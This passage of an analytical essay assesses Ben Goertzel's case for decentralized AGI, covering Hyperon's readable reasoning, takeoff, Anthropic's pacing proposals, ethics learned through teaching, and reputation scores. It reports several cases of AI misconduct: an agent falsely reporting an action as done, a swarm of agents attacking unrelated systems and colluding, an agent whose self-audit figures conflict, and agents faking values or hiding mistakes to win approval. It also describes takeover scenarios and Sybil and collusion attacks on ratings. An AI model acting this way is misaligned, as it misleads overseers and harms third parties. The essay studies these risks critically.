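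A commenter on Goertzel's post suggested checking an AI's results instead of its thoughts. In the commenter's own project, an AI agent reported completing an action it had never carried out, and a separate check of what had changed caught the false report. This method also works on opaque models, so a company could use it without adopting Hyperon.

Making the reasoning public would also create problems. A hospital can't put patients' records on a public blockchain, and attackers could study the system's weak points as easily as its defenders could. Keeping parts of the reasoning private would reduce both problems but leave less for the public to inspect.

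The futurist David Wood left a SingularityNET summit in Istanbul sympathetic to the approach. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) included AI on ASI:Chain among designs that might deliver the benefits of AGI more safely, though he warned that transparency does not solve every problem. He also hoped for AI without autonomy or a will of its own. Goertzel is building agents that pursue goals and rewrite their own code, so his approach offers only part of what Wood wants.

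### Watching a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period when AI starts improving itself and pulls away from human ability. Goertzel says nobody knows how fast it would be. He expects Hyperon's takeoff to be easier to follow because people can read the steps MOSES takes to test new programs and PLN takes to revise beliefs. He thinks a takeoff at any speed is safer if people can follow it.

That only helps if people have time to act on what they see. Goertzel told Shapira that a human-level AGI could revise its own source code and build itself new hardware, so progress would speed up. If the users of ASI:Chain needed three days to vote on an upgrade while the system improved itself every hour, it would make about 70 more changes before they decided on one. They could force it to wait for each vote, but then it might fall behind a rival that doesn't wait, which is the same choice between caution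 and speed that worries Anthropic.

Small, readable changes can also add up to a sudden jump in capability. If PLN and MOSES help each other as Hyperon's developers intend, improving one could make the other more effective. People watching might understand every change and still not foresee how much the system would gain from the changes combined.

### Copies and the network's lead

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it alone, but Goertzel argues that someone who copied ASI:Chain's code would leave behind the network's constantly updated shared knowledge, its other agents, and the reputations and deposits that help those agents work together. He calls this a soft moat because it would weaken a rogue copy without preventing anyone from making one.

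He also expects the network's lead over any copy to grow. More participants would teach the network more and help it improve faster, so a copy would fall further behind each month. He says a company's lead, by contrast, depends on secrets and shrinks when spies steal them.

Either claim holds only if most of the intelligence comes from the network rather than from its best members. If one Hyperon system does most of the useful thinking, a thief can take that system and ignore the rest. There is little evidence so far that networks work this way. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose agents all talked to each other did only slightly better on average than single agents.

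Openness also makes it harder for the network to stay ahead of a rogue copy, because the people running the copy can download any improvements the network publishes and contribute nothing. Goertzel proposes a cryptographic technique to counter this in the second part of his post. He concedes that a determined state could sometimes rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it.

If the leaders of an open-source project behave badly, its developers can copy the code and carry on without them. Participants in the network would lose this protection if a copy of the AGI were nearly worthless, and whoever controls the main network would have more power over them.

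### Attack and defense

Goertzel compares an open network to an immune system. Thousands of independent participants would look for dangerous activity, blockchain records would help trace it, and defenders would share fixes quickly. A company, by contrast, relies on its own testers to guess how an unfamiliar AI system might fail.

Having more people and agents look for flaws may not help much if repairs are slow. Anthropic reported that one of its models found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, and that the main difficulty then became fixing them quickly enough. A network could help write the repairs, but every hospital and power company would still have to install them. The network's defenders could also miss the same flaws if most of them used the same language model.

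Biological attacks are even harder to defend against, as Goertzel concedes, because nobody can recall a virus after releasing it. He imagines terrorists with an AGI only a tenth as intelligent as the network, which might still be enough to design a bioweapon. They release it, hide in a bunker for a month while most of humanity dies, and come out to take over. Defenders have to be able to detect and contain every kind of attack, even though an attacker needs only a brief lead in one field.

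He replies that secrecy at a big company wouldn't give robust protection either, since spies and rival engineers would eventually work out how to build the same thing. But he allows exceptions for a worldwide surveillance state and for a world where AGI needs giant data centers and nobody finds a way to run it on less hardware. Hyperon's builders are trying to find a way. If AGI would need data centers for ten more years without their work, small groups would have no AGI to help them make weapons during that time, and governments could use it to improve vaccines and monitor laboratories. Losing those years is probably the most serious objection to building AGI for ordinary computers, and it applies even if the network itself behaves perfectly.

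### Who would be in charge?

Goertzel argues that a company works for its shareholders and a state for its own dominance, so both put human welfare second. A network's goals would be a blend of its participants' goals, which he considers closer to the general good. How close they are would depend on who takes part and how much influence each person has. He acknowledges that large token holders could control the votes. He hopes to prevent this with reputation, broad participation and constitutional limits, but says that he and his colleagues have no fully proven solution yet.

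He also requires stewards to be competent, writing that a well-meaning one who can't keep up with the technology fails as badly as a selfish one. Companies have an advantage in emergencies because a chief executive can have engineers shut a system down at any hour without a vote. But a reckless chief executive can use the same power to keep the system running when everyone else wants it off. A network would protect better against that risk but react more slowly in an emergency.

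Even Goertzel plans to involve a company. He told Shapira about OpenBGI, a new project with a for-profit and a nonprofit arm, which would build Hyperon technology and probably become the largest user of SingularityNET's infrastructure. He is trying to write agreements that keep the for-profit arm from overpowering the nonprofit. If most of the leading developers end up working at OpenBGI, it may influence the AGI more than ordinary participants do.

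### An argument for many AGIs

Some arguments for decentralization don't depend on Hyperon. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann of the Foresight Institute argued in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) that civilization is already a superintelligence, made up of people, machines, companies and governments, with no single goal. In their view, people usually deal with one another when both sides expect to gain, so civilization tends, imperfectly, to grow in directions that benefit some people without harming others. They would add AGIs to this system rather than replace it with one AGI that has supposedly perfect goals, since people have argued for thousands of years about what those goals should be.

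Peterson and colleagues were mainly worried about a single AGI that improves suddenly and takes over. They reasoned that if its builders know how to constrain it, they should use that knowledge to release many AGIs that serve different people and keep each other in check. They argued that AGI's designers, like the writers of the US Constitution, should try to prevent the worst outcomes rather than hold out for the best one. They quoted Goertzel in support of this, so their case is not completely independent of his.

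People who know how to constrain one AGI may still not know how to balance fifty, which could fight each other or cooperate at people's expense. Peterson and colleagues pointed out that civilization has survived competition between powerful institutions with different aims. But companies and armies depend on human workers, who can refuse orders, while AGIs might not need people. The paper addresses part of this problem by proposing to give everyone tradable rights to unclaimed resources in space, since people will have only property to trade once machines do every job better than they can.

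A balance also requires that nobody attacks before it exists. Peterson and colleagues considered having all sides switch on a shared defense against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology at the same time. They admitted that whoever was ready first might attack instead, and they saw no simple answer. A government with the first AGI could also be tempted to attack.

Their plan also depends on secure computers, because AGIs could otherwise break the limits others set for them. A mathematical proof that a program is secure holds no matter how clever the attacker is, as long as the hardware works as the proof assumes. But Peterson and colleagues doubted that many people would adopt a secure system that cost even 3 percent more. They had more hope for blockchains, where thieves soon expose weak software.

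In 2016 attackers exploited a bug in a smart contract called The DAO and took about $60 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's community then adopted a new version of the blockchain in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues, who cite the case, called this a terrible precedent because it overrode the agreed rules. It is more encouraging for anyone worried about emergencies, since a large group without an owner managed to act together. But participants could override a constitutional limit on an AGI just as easily if enough of them wanted to.

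Goertzel relies less on a balance of power than some other supporters do. When Shapira asked how power would stay balanced among many superhuman AIs, he predicted that they would form a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, because agents that share ideas solve more problems than agents that hide them. He also said that a mindplex could be malevolent, and that he was counting on its members to care about people. He worries most about the stage before superintelligence, when people would be trying to use human-level AGIs for their own purposes.

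### The case for slowing down

Anthropic based its argument for restraint partly on its own work. By May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase, though people were still much better at choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic warned that if AI closed that gap and began building its own successors, rare faults in today's models could become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. It wanted leading developers in several countries to be able to slow or pause together and verify that the others had done so. It expected to take part if such a system existed, but admitted that similar arms-control systems took decades to build.

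Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a lot from watching current models go wrong. His plan would first place outside evaluators in each company with access like an employee's, then set limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seek a global agreement.

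He was alarmed partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The attack should also worry supporters of decentralized networks, because the agents could have acted as checks on one another but cooperated instead.

Goertzel responded to the June proposal by arguing that the world will not stop developing AI. He noted that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can make a country richer, so rich countries would be asking poorer ones to give up prosperity as well as military power. Governments' first reactions to Amodei gave this argument some support. According to the commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

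But Goertzel's answer is a stronger objection to a pause than to pacing. In November, Amodei (2026) himself called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments and companies can evidently agree on some restraint, though these measures fall far short of a speed limit.

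Amodei's plan also depends on scarce hardware. He supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those restrictions would achieve little if AGI could run on ordinary computers, so he and Goertzel disagree partly about what hardware AGI needs, an engineering question that experiments could help settle.

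OpenAI's plan, as Goertzel quotes it, includes a stronger government body to evaluate advanced models, but "not to approve or block deployments". He doubts that OpenAI can make its models favor defense, because customers decide how to use them and one customer may be an army. He also objects that anyone with the weights can undo the defensive training. But as long as OpenAI keeps its weights secret, only its staff and anyone who steals the weights could do that. If a network shared its neural weights openly, anyone could.

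Both men have an interest in the outcome. Amodei's company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and he says a coordinated slowdown would let developers work on safety without losing commercial advantage. That would suit the companies already in front. Goertzel has more to gain from speed. When Shapira asked whether he would double the pace of everyone's research if he could, he said yes, because he expects to reach AGI before the big companies do. That is uncomfortably close to the position he attributes to OpenAI, that safety depends on the right team getting there first.

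### Decentralization or Hyperon's design?

Several of Goertzel's claims are about Hyperon and would not apply to decentralized networks in general, since an open network could consist entirely of opaque language models.

| Condition | What the claim mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Need for giant hardware | Hyperon's learning methods |
| Observability | Hyperon's readable knowledge, with public access through the blockchain |
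| Speed of takeoff | Hyperon's readable, step-by-step changes |
| Ease of copying | A network that supplies most of the intelligence |
| Lead over copies | A network that improves faster as it grows |
| Offense against defense | Many independent defenders, helped by readable reasoning |
| Stewardship | Shared control |

Observability is the most convincing of these claims, but a company could get most of its benefits without decentralizing. It could run Hyperon privately, let Amodei's embedded evaluators search the Atomspace, and switch the system off if they found something alarming. The weaknesses Goertzel concedes all concern the open network: a small group with a brief lead in biology, a state that rebuilds the network's advantages, and people who capture its governance. To show that decentralization itself makes AGI safer, he would need to compare similar Hyperon systems under one owner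 and under many, and find that the shared ones did less harm or recovered from mistakes sooner.

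## How would the network learn ethics by taking part in human life?

Public audits could reveal that an AI has bad values, but it would still need a way to acquire good ones. Supporters of decentralized AGI want agents to learn these values much as children do, by doing things with people who correct them and explain why. Goertzel and his colleagues have worked on this idea for almost two decades, first for OpenCog and then for Hyperon.

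### Stages of ethical development

At AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj presented a theory of how an AGI's ethics might mature. They combined Lawrence Kohlberg's account of moral development in people, which is about reasoning and justice, with Carol Gilligan's, which is about empathy and relationships. In their theory, an AGI would need both to get beyond a childish ethics. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) reproduced the theory's stages, each of which depends on a certain kind of thinking.

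| Stage | Thinking it depends on | Typical ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | That of an infant or small child | Erratic empathy and no consistent regard for other people's rights or feelings |
| Conventional | Concrete | The Golden Rule, fairness, and law and order, with empathy mostly for those like oneself |
| Mature | Abstract | Coherent principles, with reason extending empathy to unfamiliar people and sometimes overruling it |
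| Enlightened | Reflective | Compassion for all sentient beings, no claim to moral certainty, and willingness to revise one's deepest beliefs |

Suppose an agent schedules patients at a clinic. At the conventional stage, it might schedule them in order of arrival because that is the rule and it seems fair. At the mature stage, it would let a man with chest pain go first and could explain why this is consistent with the rule's purpose.

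In this theory, good ethics requires the ability to think abstractly, because an agent without it can't work out what it owes to people unlike any it has met. But that ability isn't enough, since a clever fraudster has it too. Teaching also has to move the system up through the stages. Goertzel and Pitt reported no experiment in which an AI had moved up through them.

They also revised the theory so that maturity requires six kinds of memory to work together. Episodic memory lets the system compare a situation with earlier ones. Sensorimotor memory mirrors what others feel. Declarative memory holds principles to reason from, and procedural memory holds good habits. Attentional memory helps the system notice that a situation raises an ethical question, and intentional memory helps it manage its own goals, such as when deciding whether the ends justify the means. An agent that lacked only attentional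 memory might know every privacy rule and still tell a neighbor about a patient's diagnosis.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt didn't think anyone could guarantee that an advanced AGI would be friendly to people. They proposed nine ways to make it more likely:

1. Design the AGI so that it can acquire and combine all these kinds of ethical knowledge.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, in an order that suits its development.
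3. Give it stable goals arranged in a hierarchy.
4. Keep its early self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Connect it tightly to the "Global Brain", the combined system of people, computers and the internet.
6. Help people with opposing views reach deep agreement.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and ethical theory together.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

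The second, fourth and eighth are the ones meant to keep ethics in step with ability.

Teaching in the right order means starting with everyday situations. An AGI that has never had to share anything would learn little from a lecture on justice, because it couldn't connect the words to the rest of what it knows. Teachers should give reasons for their praise and blame, and follow their own principles where the AGI can see them. In the earlier *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel likewise wanted an AGI to find its principles exemplified in its own experience. If a teacher breaks a rule, Goertzel and Pitt want the AGI to ask about it, since the answer may reveal an exception. They planned to try this in a virtual world, where human players would teach OpenCog game characters, which would also watch how the players treated one another.

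Slow early self-improvement is meant to keep an AGI from changing itself in isolation. Goertzel and Pitt think it is less likely to go astray if it consults people and other AGIs as it rewrites its code. They note that this is almost the opposite of "boxing", confining an AI and limiting its contact with the world. This approach works only if the AGI has a strong built-in wish to consult others, so that part of its character has to be right before the teaching can protect anyone.

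The eighth way requires time. At each new level of intelligence, researchers would study how their systems behaved, revise their ideas about ethics, and change the next design. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to start early because slower computers and cruder tools would keep development slow enough for ethical theory to keep up. In 2012 they saw no danger of practical work getting ahead of theory. By 2026 the computers and tools were far better, so this was no longer a reason to hurry. Goertzel still favored doubling the pace of research, which would halve the time for learning from each stage.

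### From a correction to a principle

Hyperon's builders expect its early systems to work in education, health care, science and art. Suppose a tutoring agent writes a pupil's history essay because she asked it to. Her teacher objects, explaining that the pupil was supposed to practice making an argument. The agent stores the episode in the Atomspace, including the pupil's request, what the agent did, and the teacher's objection and reason.

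After a few dozen corrections, the system searches its episodes for patterns. It finds that people object when it does work that someone is trying to learn to do, and it stores this as a principle with a degree of confidence. When another agent is helping a man relearn to write after a stroke, Hyperon's reasoning method, PLN, applies the principle, and the agent lets him finish the sentence himself.

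The same principle could do harm if the man had only ten minutes to complete an insurance form. A nurse would have to step in, and her correction would become another episode from which the system could learn when the principle doesn't apply.

Goertzel and Pitt describe in general terms how OpenCog would store the feedback, look for patterns in it, and reason from those patterns in new situations. They would also give the system an initial bias toward seeking its teacher's approval. That would make it listen, but it could also win approval by hiding its mistakes. In a later post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel put less weight on approval. He expected OpenCog to absorb human values through many kinds of joint activity with people, as well as from being told that an action was good or bad.

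The table compares this route with ethical fine-tuning.

| Step | Taking part in human life | Ethical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A case comes up | During real work, with real consequences | In a set of requests that developers write or collect |
| Someone responds | A teacher or affected person objects and gives a reason | A person or another model rates the answer, sometimes against written principles |
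| The system keeps the lesson | As a readable episode | As small changes to many weights |
| It meets a new case | It reasons from similar episodes and explicit principles | The adjusted weights produce an answer |
| Someone finds a bad lesson | They can edit or delete it | Developers usually have to train the model again |

The biggest advantage is the readable record. If the tutoring agent refuses to help a blind pupil with her essay, someone can look up the principle responsible and fix it. The biggest disadvantage is that people get hurt while the system learns. A company can let its model make its early mistakes in tests, but an agent that learns in a hospital makes them on patients. Serious cases are also rare, so an agent could work for years without encountering the most important one.

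A single company could do all of this on its own machines. In a decentralized network, agents with different owners would have to share lessons with each other. Agents that share an Atomspace can use the same episodes, but separate systems form their own concepts and might not understand one another's records. Goertzel and Pitt planned a tool called Psynese to translate thoughts between OpenCog systems, but nobody had implemented it by 2012. To protect privacy, a hospital might also share the principle about helping stroke patients without the stories behind it, so the agents receiving it would know the rule but not the exceptions.

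### The value learning and value evolution theses

Goertzel stated the theory behind this kind of teaching in a 2015 post for the IEET and then in a journal article, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016). His value learning thesis is about a system that grows from below human-level intelligence to human level. It assumes that:

- people teach the system to maintain some variety of human values, with reasonable consistency and thoroughness;
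- they teach these values through its own dealings with people in real situations, as well as in the abstract;
- it generally has little computing power beyond the minimum it needs, given its design, to do what its teachers ask.

If so, Goertzel thinks that once the system reaches human level, it will very likely act, and judge people's actions, basically in line with human values.

Goertzel argues that pretending to have human values takes more work than having them. A liar has to know what an honest person would do, work out what he wants, and keep the two apart, which gets harder as the lies multiply. Goertzel adds that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He also mentions mirror neurons, brain cells thought to let people understand others using some of the same machinery they use to be themselves.

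The assumption that computing power is limited matters because a system with plenty to spare could pretend to have human values. That limit would be hard to guarantee in a network meant to keep adding machines. A system could also just learn what makes the teacher complain, which takes less computation than either having human values or faking them. A tutoring agent could avoid every complaint by never writing essays while the teacher is watching. This behavior could come from a rule that happens to fit the lessons it received, without any secret plan.

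Goertzel accepts that the thesis may be truer of some designs than others. When he applied it to OpenCog, he found support only for a limited version. He expected such a system to hold roughly its teachers' values but to make them more consistent, for example by caring about a starving child on another continent as much as one nearby. Many teachers would admire that, but some would be shocked that the agent cared no more about their own children than about anyone else's.

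The value evolution thesis is about what happens next. It compares an AGI with a population of people who share roughly its values and gradually upgrade their own brains. Goertzel proposes that the range of minds likely to develop from the AGI will closely resemble the range likely to develop from the people. He assumes that:

- the AGI really holds a human value system and isn't faking it;
- that value system accepts substrate independence, the idea that what matters about a mind is its patterns and not whether it runs on neurons or chips;
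- both the AGI and the people improve themselves conservatively, studying each change beforehand and reversing those that turn out badly.

Under these conditions, the AGI and the people would see each other as basically the same kind of being, so Goertzel expects them to change themselves in similar ways. He says he could be wrong if substrate independence is false or if small initial differences grow into huge ones, although he suspects that differences among the people would then grow as well.

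This thesis is weaker than it may seem. Goertzel expects both upgraded humans and the AGI's descendants to end up with values radically different from today's, just as modern people have dropped values that cave dwellers considered essential. The thesis could hold even if the AGI's descendants horrified everyone alive now, as long as upgraded humans would have become equally horrifying. Whether the AGI could keep its original goals while rewriting itself is a separate problem.

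Goertzel called both theses vaguely stated and very weakly justified, though he thought them more solid than the case for fearing AGI. He hoped researchers would soon be able to test value learning in the lab.

### An agent reads a paper about honesty

*Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (Goertzel, 2026) describes the closest thing to a demonstration so far, a conversation with Max Botnick, the first OmegaClaw agent, on SingularityNET's internal chat server. The agent uses ordinary language models for dialogue, along with a fairly small amount of Hyperon's symbolic memory and reasoning.

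Patrick Hammer, OmegaClaw's main developer, had told the agent that honesty is the best policy. Goertzel wanted to explain exceptions, such as lying to an armed robber about how much money you have. The agent seemed confused, so Goertzel produced a 30-page mathematical paper on the subject with help from three commercial language models, GPT-5.5-Pro, Claude and Gemini. The paper's main claim is that self-deception no longer benefits an agent that can play a role without changing its record of the evidence. The paper also claims that lying to others hurts the liar when agents deal with each other repeatedly and can check what was said.

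The agent replied that the paper assumed the agent could detect its own dishonesty. As evidence against this, it cited an earlier audit in which it had recorded seven beliefs about itself. It said five were inflated and that it had not noticed until a colleague named Kevin challenged it. Beliefs it had formed in one context could contradict beliefs from another without the agent ever comparing them. It proposed scheduled audits, whether or not it suspected a problem.

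Goertzel agreed and added a new theorem to the paper, which limits the system's total dishonesty, *H*:

*H* ≤ (ε + *K* + 2λζ) / (λθ − *B*)

Here λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is how much of the hidden dishonesty the audits expose, ζ is the error in the audits, *K* is their overhead, *B* reflects the burden of honest repair, and ε is a further constant. If the audits expose nothing, θ is zero and the formula gives no useful limit, however large the penalty. When θ is above zero, raising the penalty with the other values fixed moves the limit towards 2ζ/θ but no further, so better audits eventually matter more than harsher penalties.

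The agent then estimated θ from its own past, using numbers that didn't match its first account. It wrote that Kevin had caught two of seven inflated beliefs, which gave a θ of about 0.286. With five inflated beliefs, θ should be 1 if Kevin exposed all of them and 0.4 if he exposed two. Goertzel presents the estimate as a sign that the agent was connecting the mathematics to its own experience, and he doesn't mention the conflict.

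The post's subtitle says the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly", but by the agent's own account it had written new code without yet changing how it normally operated. A few days after the conversation, Goertzel asked the agent whether it could add audits for contradictions. It answered that it had already built and validated several pieces of code, but that they weren't running in its main loop. It described the scheduled audits as "validated but dormant" and asked whether he wanted them switched on.

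Goertzel describes one conversation, not a controlled experiment. He didn't compare the agent with the same language model without Hyperon, repeat the exchange with fresh copies, have someone independent check the agent's claims against its logs, or measure whether it became more honest. A useful test would put the agent in situations where lying helps it finish a job, before and after activating the audits. Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw agents sometimes misunderstood a request completely or broke their own code, and that they didn't yet have the sophisticated goal system he was planning.

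The agent's objection to the theorem was still good, and the agent seems to have made it before Goertzel thought of it. The objection is evidence that an agent with a long memory can use its past mistakes in ethical reasoning, though it doesn't show whether the agent would also behave better.

### Who taught the agent its ethics?

Companies had already trained the agent's language models on a huge amount of writing about honesty before the agent interacted with anyone at SingularityNET. Companies also normally fine-tune commercial chat models to discuss such subjects responsibly. The agent could have learned to talk thoughtfully about self-deception from that training, with Hyperon adding little more than a memory of the audit.

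Goertzel's own earlier work makes this explanation more plausible. In *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well* (2023), he reported that GPT-4 could already judge fairly well how good an action was from a written description, and he concluded that ethical reasoning isn't one of the harder problems in AGI. If a model can judge actions this well without joining a network, an OmegaClaw agent's good ethical reasoning doesn't show that it learned anything from the network.

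Language models also learn ethics in the reverse of the order Goertzel and Pitt recommended. Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to learn to share before it heard about abstract justice, but a language model can explain Kant's categorical imperative without ever having shared anything.

Researchers could partly separate the two sources of ethics by teaching agents a norm that isn't in the training data, such as a clinic's unusual custom about who hears test results first. After several weeks of corrections, they would check whether the agent applied the custom correctly in new cases, then delete the stored episodes and see whether the behavior disappeared. They could also keep the memories and replace the language model. If the agent's values then changed, most of them probably came from the company that trained the original model.

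Until someone does this, a network of such agents may just inherit the values of the companies it's supposed to replace. Those values might make the network safer at first, but that safety would be weak evidence that it can learn ethics through participation.

### Understanding values without adopting them

An agent might learn everything about human values from people and still not care about those values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general idea that, with some caveats, an AI's intelligence puts almost no limit on its final goals the orthogonality thesis.

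Goertzel told Shapira that this thesis was "very dishonest and misleading". Shapira broke the dispute into three claims. Goertzel thought the first, that a highly intelligent AI with terrible values is possible, was probably true. He was less sure about the second, that such AIs make up a large share of possible minds. The third, that people will build such an AI, was the only one he considered important. In his view, a mind's goals grow together with the rest of it, so facts about randomly chosen minds reveal little about an AI that people have raised. He compared the concern to worrying that a random child wouldn't love him, when he had brought up his own.

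He's right that the orthogonality thesis doesn't show that a carefully taught AI would turn out badly. But it does mean that we can't rely on an AI's intelligence to correct bad teaching. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, made a more modest objection that is harder to dismiss. He argued that human values are more difficult to learn and internalize than most other concepts, so an otherwise intelligent AI might end up with different values from the ones its teachers intended.

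In his 2015 post, Goertzel drew on Richard Loosemore's reply to a well-known example in which an AI, told to make people happy, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that an AI that did this while knowing nobody wanted it would have made similar mistakes much earlier, such as writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks, and so would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous. This argument works well against an AI that pursues instructions in absurd ways, but less well against one that follows instructions because doing so is useful to it, since such an AI could stack blocks correctly for years.

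Goertzel also told Shapira that raising a compassionate child is "not that hard", and that three of his own had grown into nice adults. Shapira asked how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it was, and said that engineers would have to give an AGI a suitable design, with compassion among its top goals, before raising it. He and Pitt had explained in 2012 why that is a large task. They traced human empathy partly to infants' physical contact with their parents and people's ability to breathe in rhythm, and warned that copying a human-like mind into a robot or a chat window wouldn't reliably copy its ethics. An open network would add another difficulty, because thousands of strangers would help raise the AGI.

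Goertzel has a mathematical argument that a suitably designed AGI that is already compassionate will probably stay that way. He has no comparable argument that a nasty one would become compassionate as it grew more intelligent, so he is unconvinced that it would. The early teaching therefore has to work, because he can't count on superintelligence to make a nasty AGI compassionate later.

Even convergence might not be reassuring. In 2015 Goertzel suspected that nearly all superintelligences would come to share some universal values, centered on joy, growth and choice. But he thought these values were so abstract that they probably allowed for many value systems people today would find abhorrent.

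## How would ratings from many participants shape behavior?

Many people who hire an agent for a ten-minute job will rate it, though few will teach it ethics. Supporters of decentralized AGI want to combine those ratings into a reputation score for each participant, so that trustworthy agents get more work. Kolonin and colleagues designed such a system for SingularityNET in 2018. They wanted reputation to replace computing power and money as the source of influence over a blockchain's decisions. They also thought that a network developing toward general intelligence would need reliable scores to prevent "various pathologies".

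### How the score works

Their starting point was PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a link from a popular page counts for more than a link from an obscure one. In the same way, a rating counts for more if the rater has a good reputation. It also counts for more if the rater paid a lot for the job, which makes false ratings expensive. In its simplest form, the formula for an agent's latest ratings is:

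*D* = Σ(*F* × *G* × *R*) / Σ(*G* × *R*)

Σ is the sum over everyone who rated the agent during the period. *F* is the rating a customer gave, from 0 to 1 in the examples below. *G* is what the customer paid, and *R* is the customer's own reputation at the end of the previous period. *D* is therefore an average of the ratings, each weighted by *G* × *R*.

The system divides *D* by the highest value anyone in the network achieved, which gives *P*, and blends the result with the agent's earlier reputation:

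new reputation = (*T* × old reputation + *t* × *P*) / (*T* + *t*)

*T* is the time that the old reputation covers, and *t* is the length of the latest period. Suppose an agent has a reputation of 0.9 after nine months and then cheats everyone for a month, so that *P* is 0. Its reputation falls only to 0.81, so an agent could earn a good reputation on small jobs and then use it to cheat on large ones.

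Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, instead gave the old reputation a fixed weight in calculating the new one. In their best combination of settings, that weight was 10 percent. Ignoring a final rescaling, the same agent would fall from 0.9 to 0.09 after one bad period, then return to about 0.91 after one perfect period. This lets agents recover too easily after behaving badly, but a larger weight would let them keep a good reputation for longer after they turn bad.

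The full 2018 design also has separate scores for different kinds of work, such as stock prediction and pizza delivery, and for different aspects of it, such as quality and timeliness. A high score for translation would therefore not automatically make someone look like a good doctor. This is consistent with how *Reputation* (De Filippi, Shimony and Tenorio-Fornés, 2021) defines reputation in blockchain systems, as someone's standing "in a specific domain".

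In one version of the design, several reputation agencies each calculate everyone's score, and the network accepts the result once enough of them submit identical lists of scores. If too few agree, nobody's score changes. This decentralized version still needs administrators, who get a warning when that happens.

### How scores affect who gets work

Suppose three agents offer the same service and have reputations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If customers always pick the highest score, the first agent gets all the work. If they choose in proportion to the scores, the agents get 50, 33 and 17 percent of it. If they choose at random among agents above 0.4, the first two get half each.

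Kolonin, Duong and colleagues (2022), in *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity*, compared the first two rules in a simulated market where 1,000 agents, most of them both buyers and sellers, traded ten kinds of goods for six months. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.76 when customers picked the top score and 0.89 when they chose in proportion to the scores. A measure of inequality, adjusted for the quality of each agent's goods, was 0.43 under the first rule and 0.26 under the second. Their explanation is that an agent near the top attracts customers, whose ratings keep it there, while better agents further down never get a chance to prove themselves.

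Choosing agents in proportion to their ratings is a good rule when the worst outcome is a mediocre translation, but a poor one for dangerous work, because an agent with a terrible record would still get some of it. A network could require a minimum rating for sensitive tasks and use proportional choice for the rest.

Ratings don't directly change an agent's values. A bad agent may lose customers, or its owner may notice the lost income and fix the agent. An agent that learns from its own results could change its behavior without the owner's help. All of these processes favor whatever behavior earns high ratings, as does fine-tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers.

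### False accounts and friendly ratings

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence over ratings or votes. To see how weighting ratings by reputation affects such an attack, suppose three customers with reputations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 each pay the same price and rate an agent 1, 0.8 and 0. The weighted average is (0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.87. A rival then opens ten false accounts that all rate the agent 0.

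| Ratings counted | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Three customers | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| With ten false accounts of reputation 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| With ten false accounts of reputation 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Weighting softens the attack if new accounts start with a low reputation, though the agent's score still falls a long way. If they start with a high one, the attack does slightly more damage than it would under a plain average. But a low starting reputation gives honest newcomers almost no say. In the 2019 simulations, the best combination of settings started newcomers at 0.9, which could work because the payments limited the damage.

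Weighting ratings by payment also helps a lot in this example. If the three customers paid 100 tokens each and the ten false accounts, with reputations of 0.1, paid 1 token each, the weighted average would fall only to 0.86. To push it down to 0.52, the attacker would have to spend 1,000 tokens at the rival's shop. But praising an accomplice is much cheaper, because the accomplice receives the money and the two can reuse it.

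The 2019 version left out the division in the first formula, so it added ratings up instead of averaging them. Under its standard settings, a rating of 0 added nothing, so the ten false accounts could no longer lower a rival's score, though they could still raise an accomplice's. An honest agent with many customers would also outscore an equally good one with few.

Better identity checks would make false accounts harder to create. In *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, the blogger sphelps warns that any reputation system is vulnerable if people can create unlimited agents, and discusses services such as Worldcoin and BrightID that try to give each human only one identity. Tomašev and colleagues would tie every agent, including agents that other agents create, to the verified legal identity of an owner. One person may still have good reasons to own 1,000 agents, so the network would also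 have to limit the combined weight of those agents' ratings.

Identity checks don't stop real participants from colluding. Two companies' agents could praise each other after every job, and both would gain. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching payment records for suspicious patterns, such as money that ends up back with its sender. They also warn that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together by watching the market, without exchanging messages. Agents might learn to trade favorable ratings in the same way, and investigators would then have no agreement to find.

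### Tests in simulated markets

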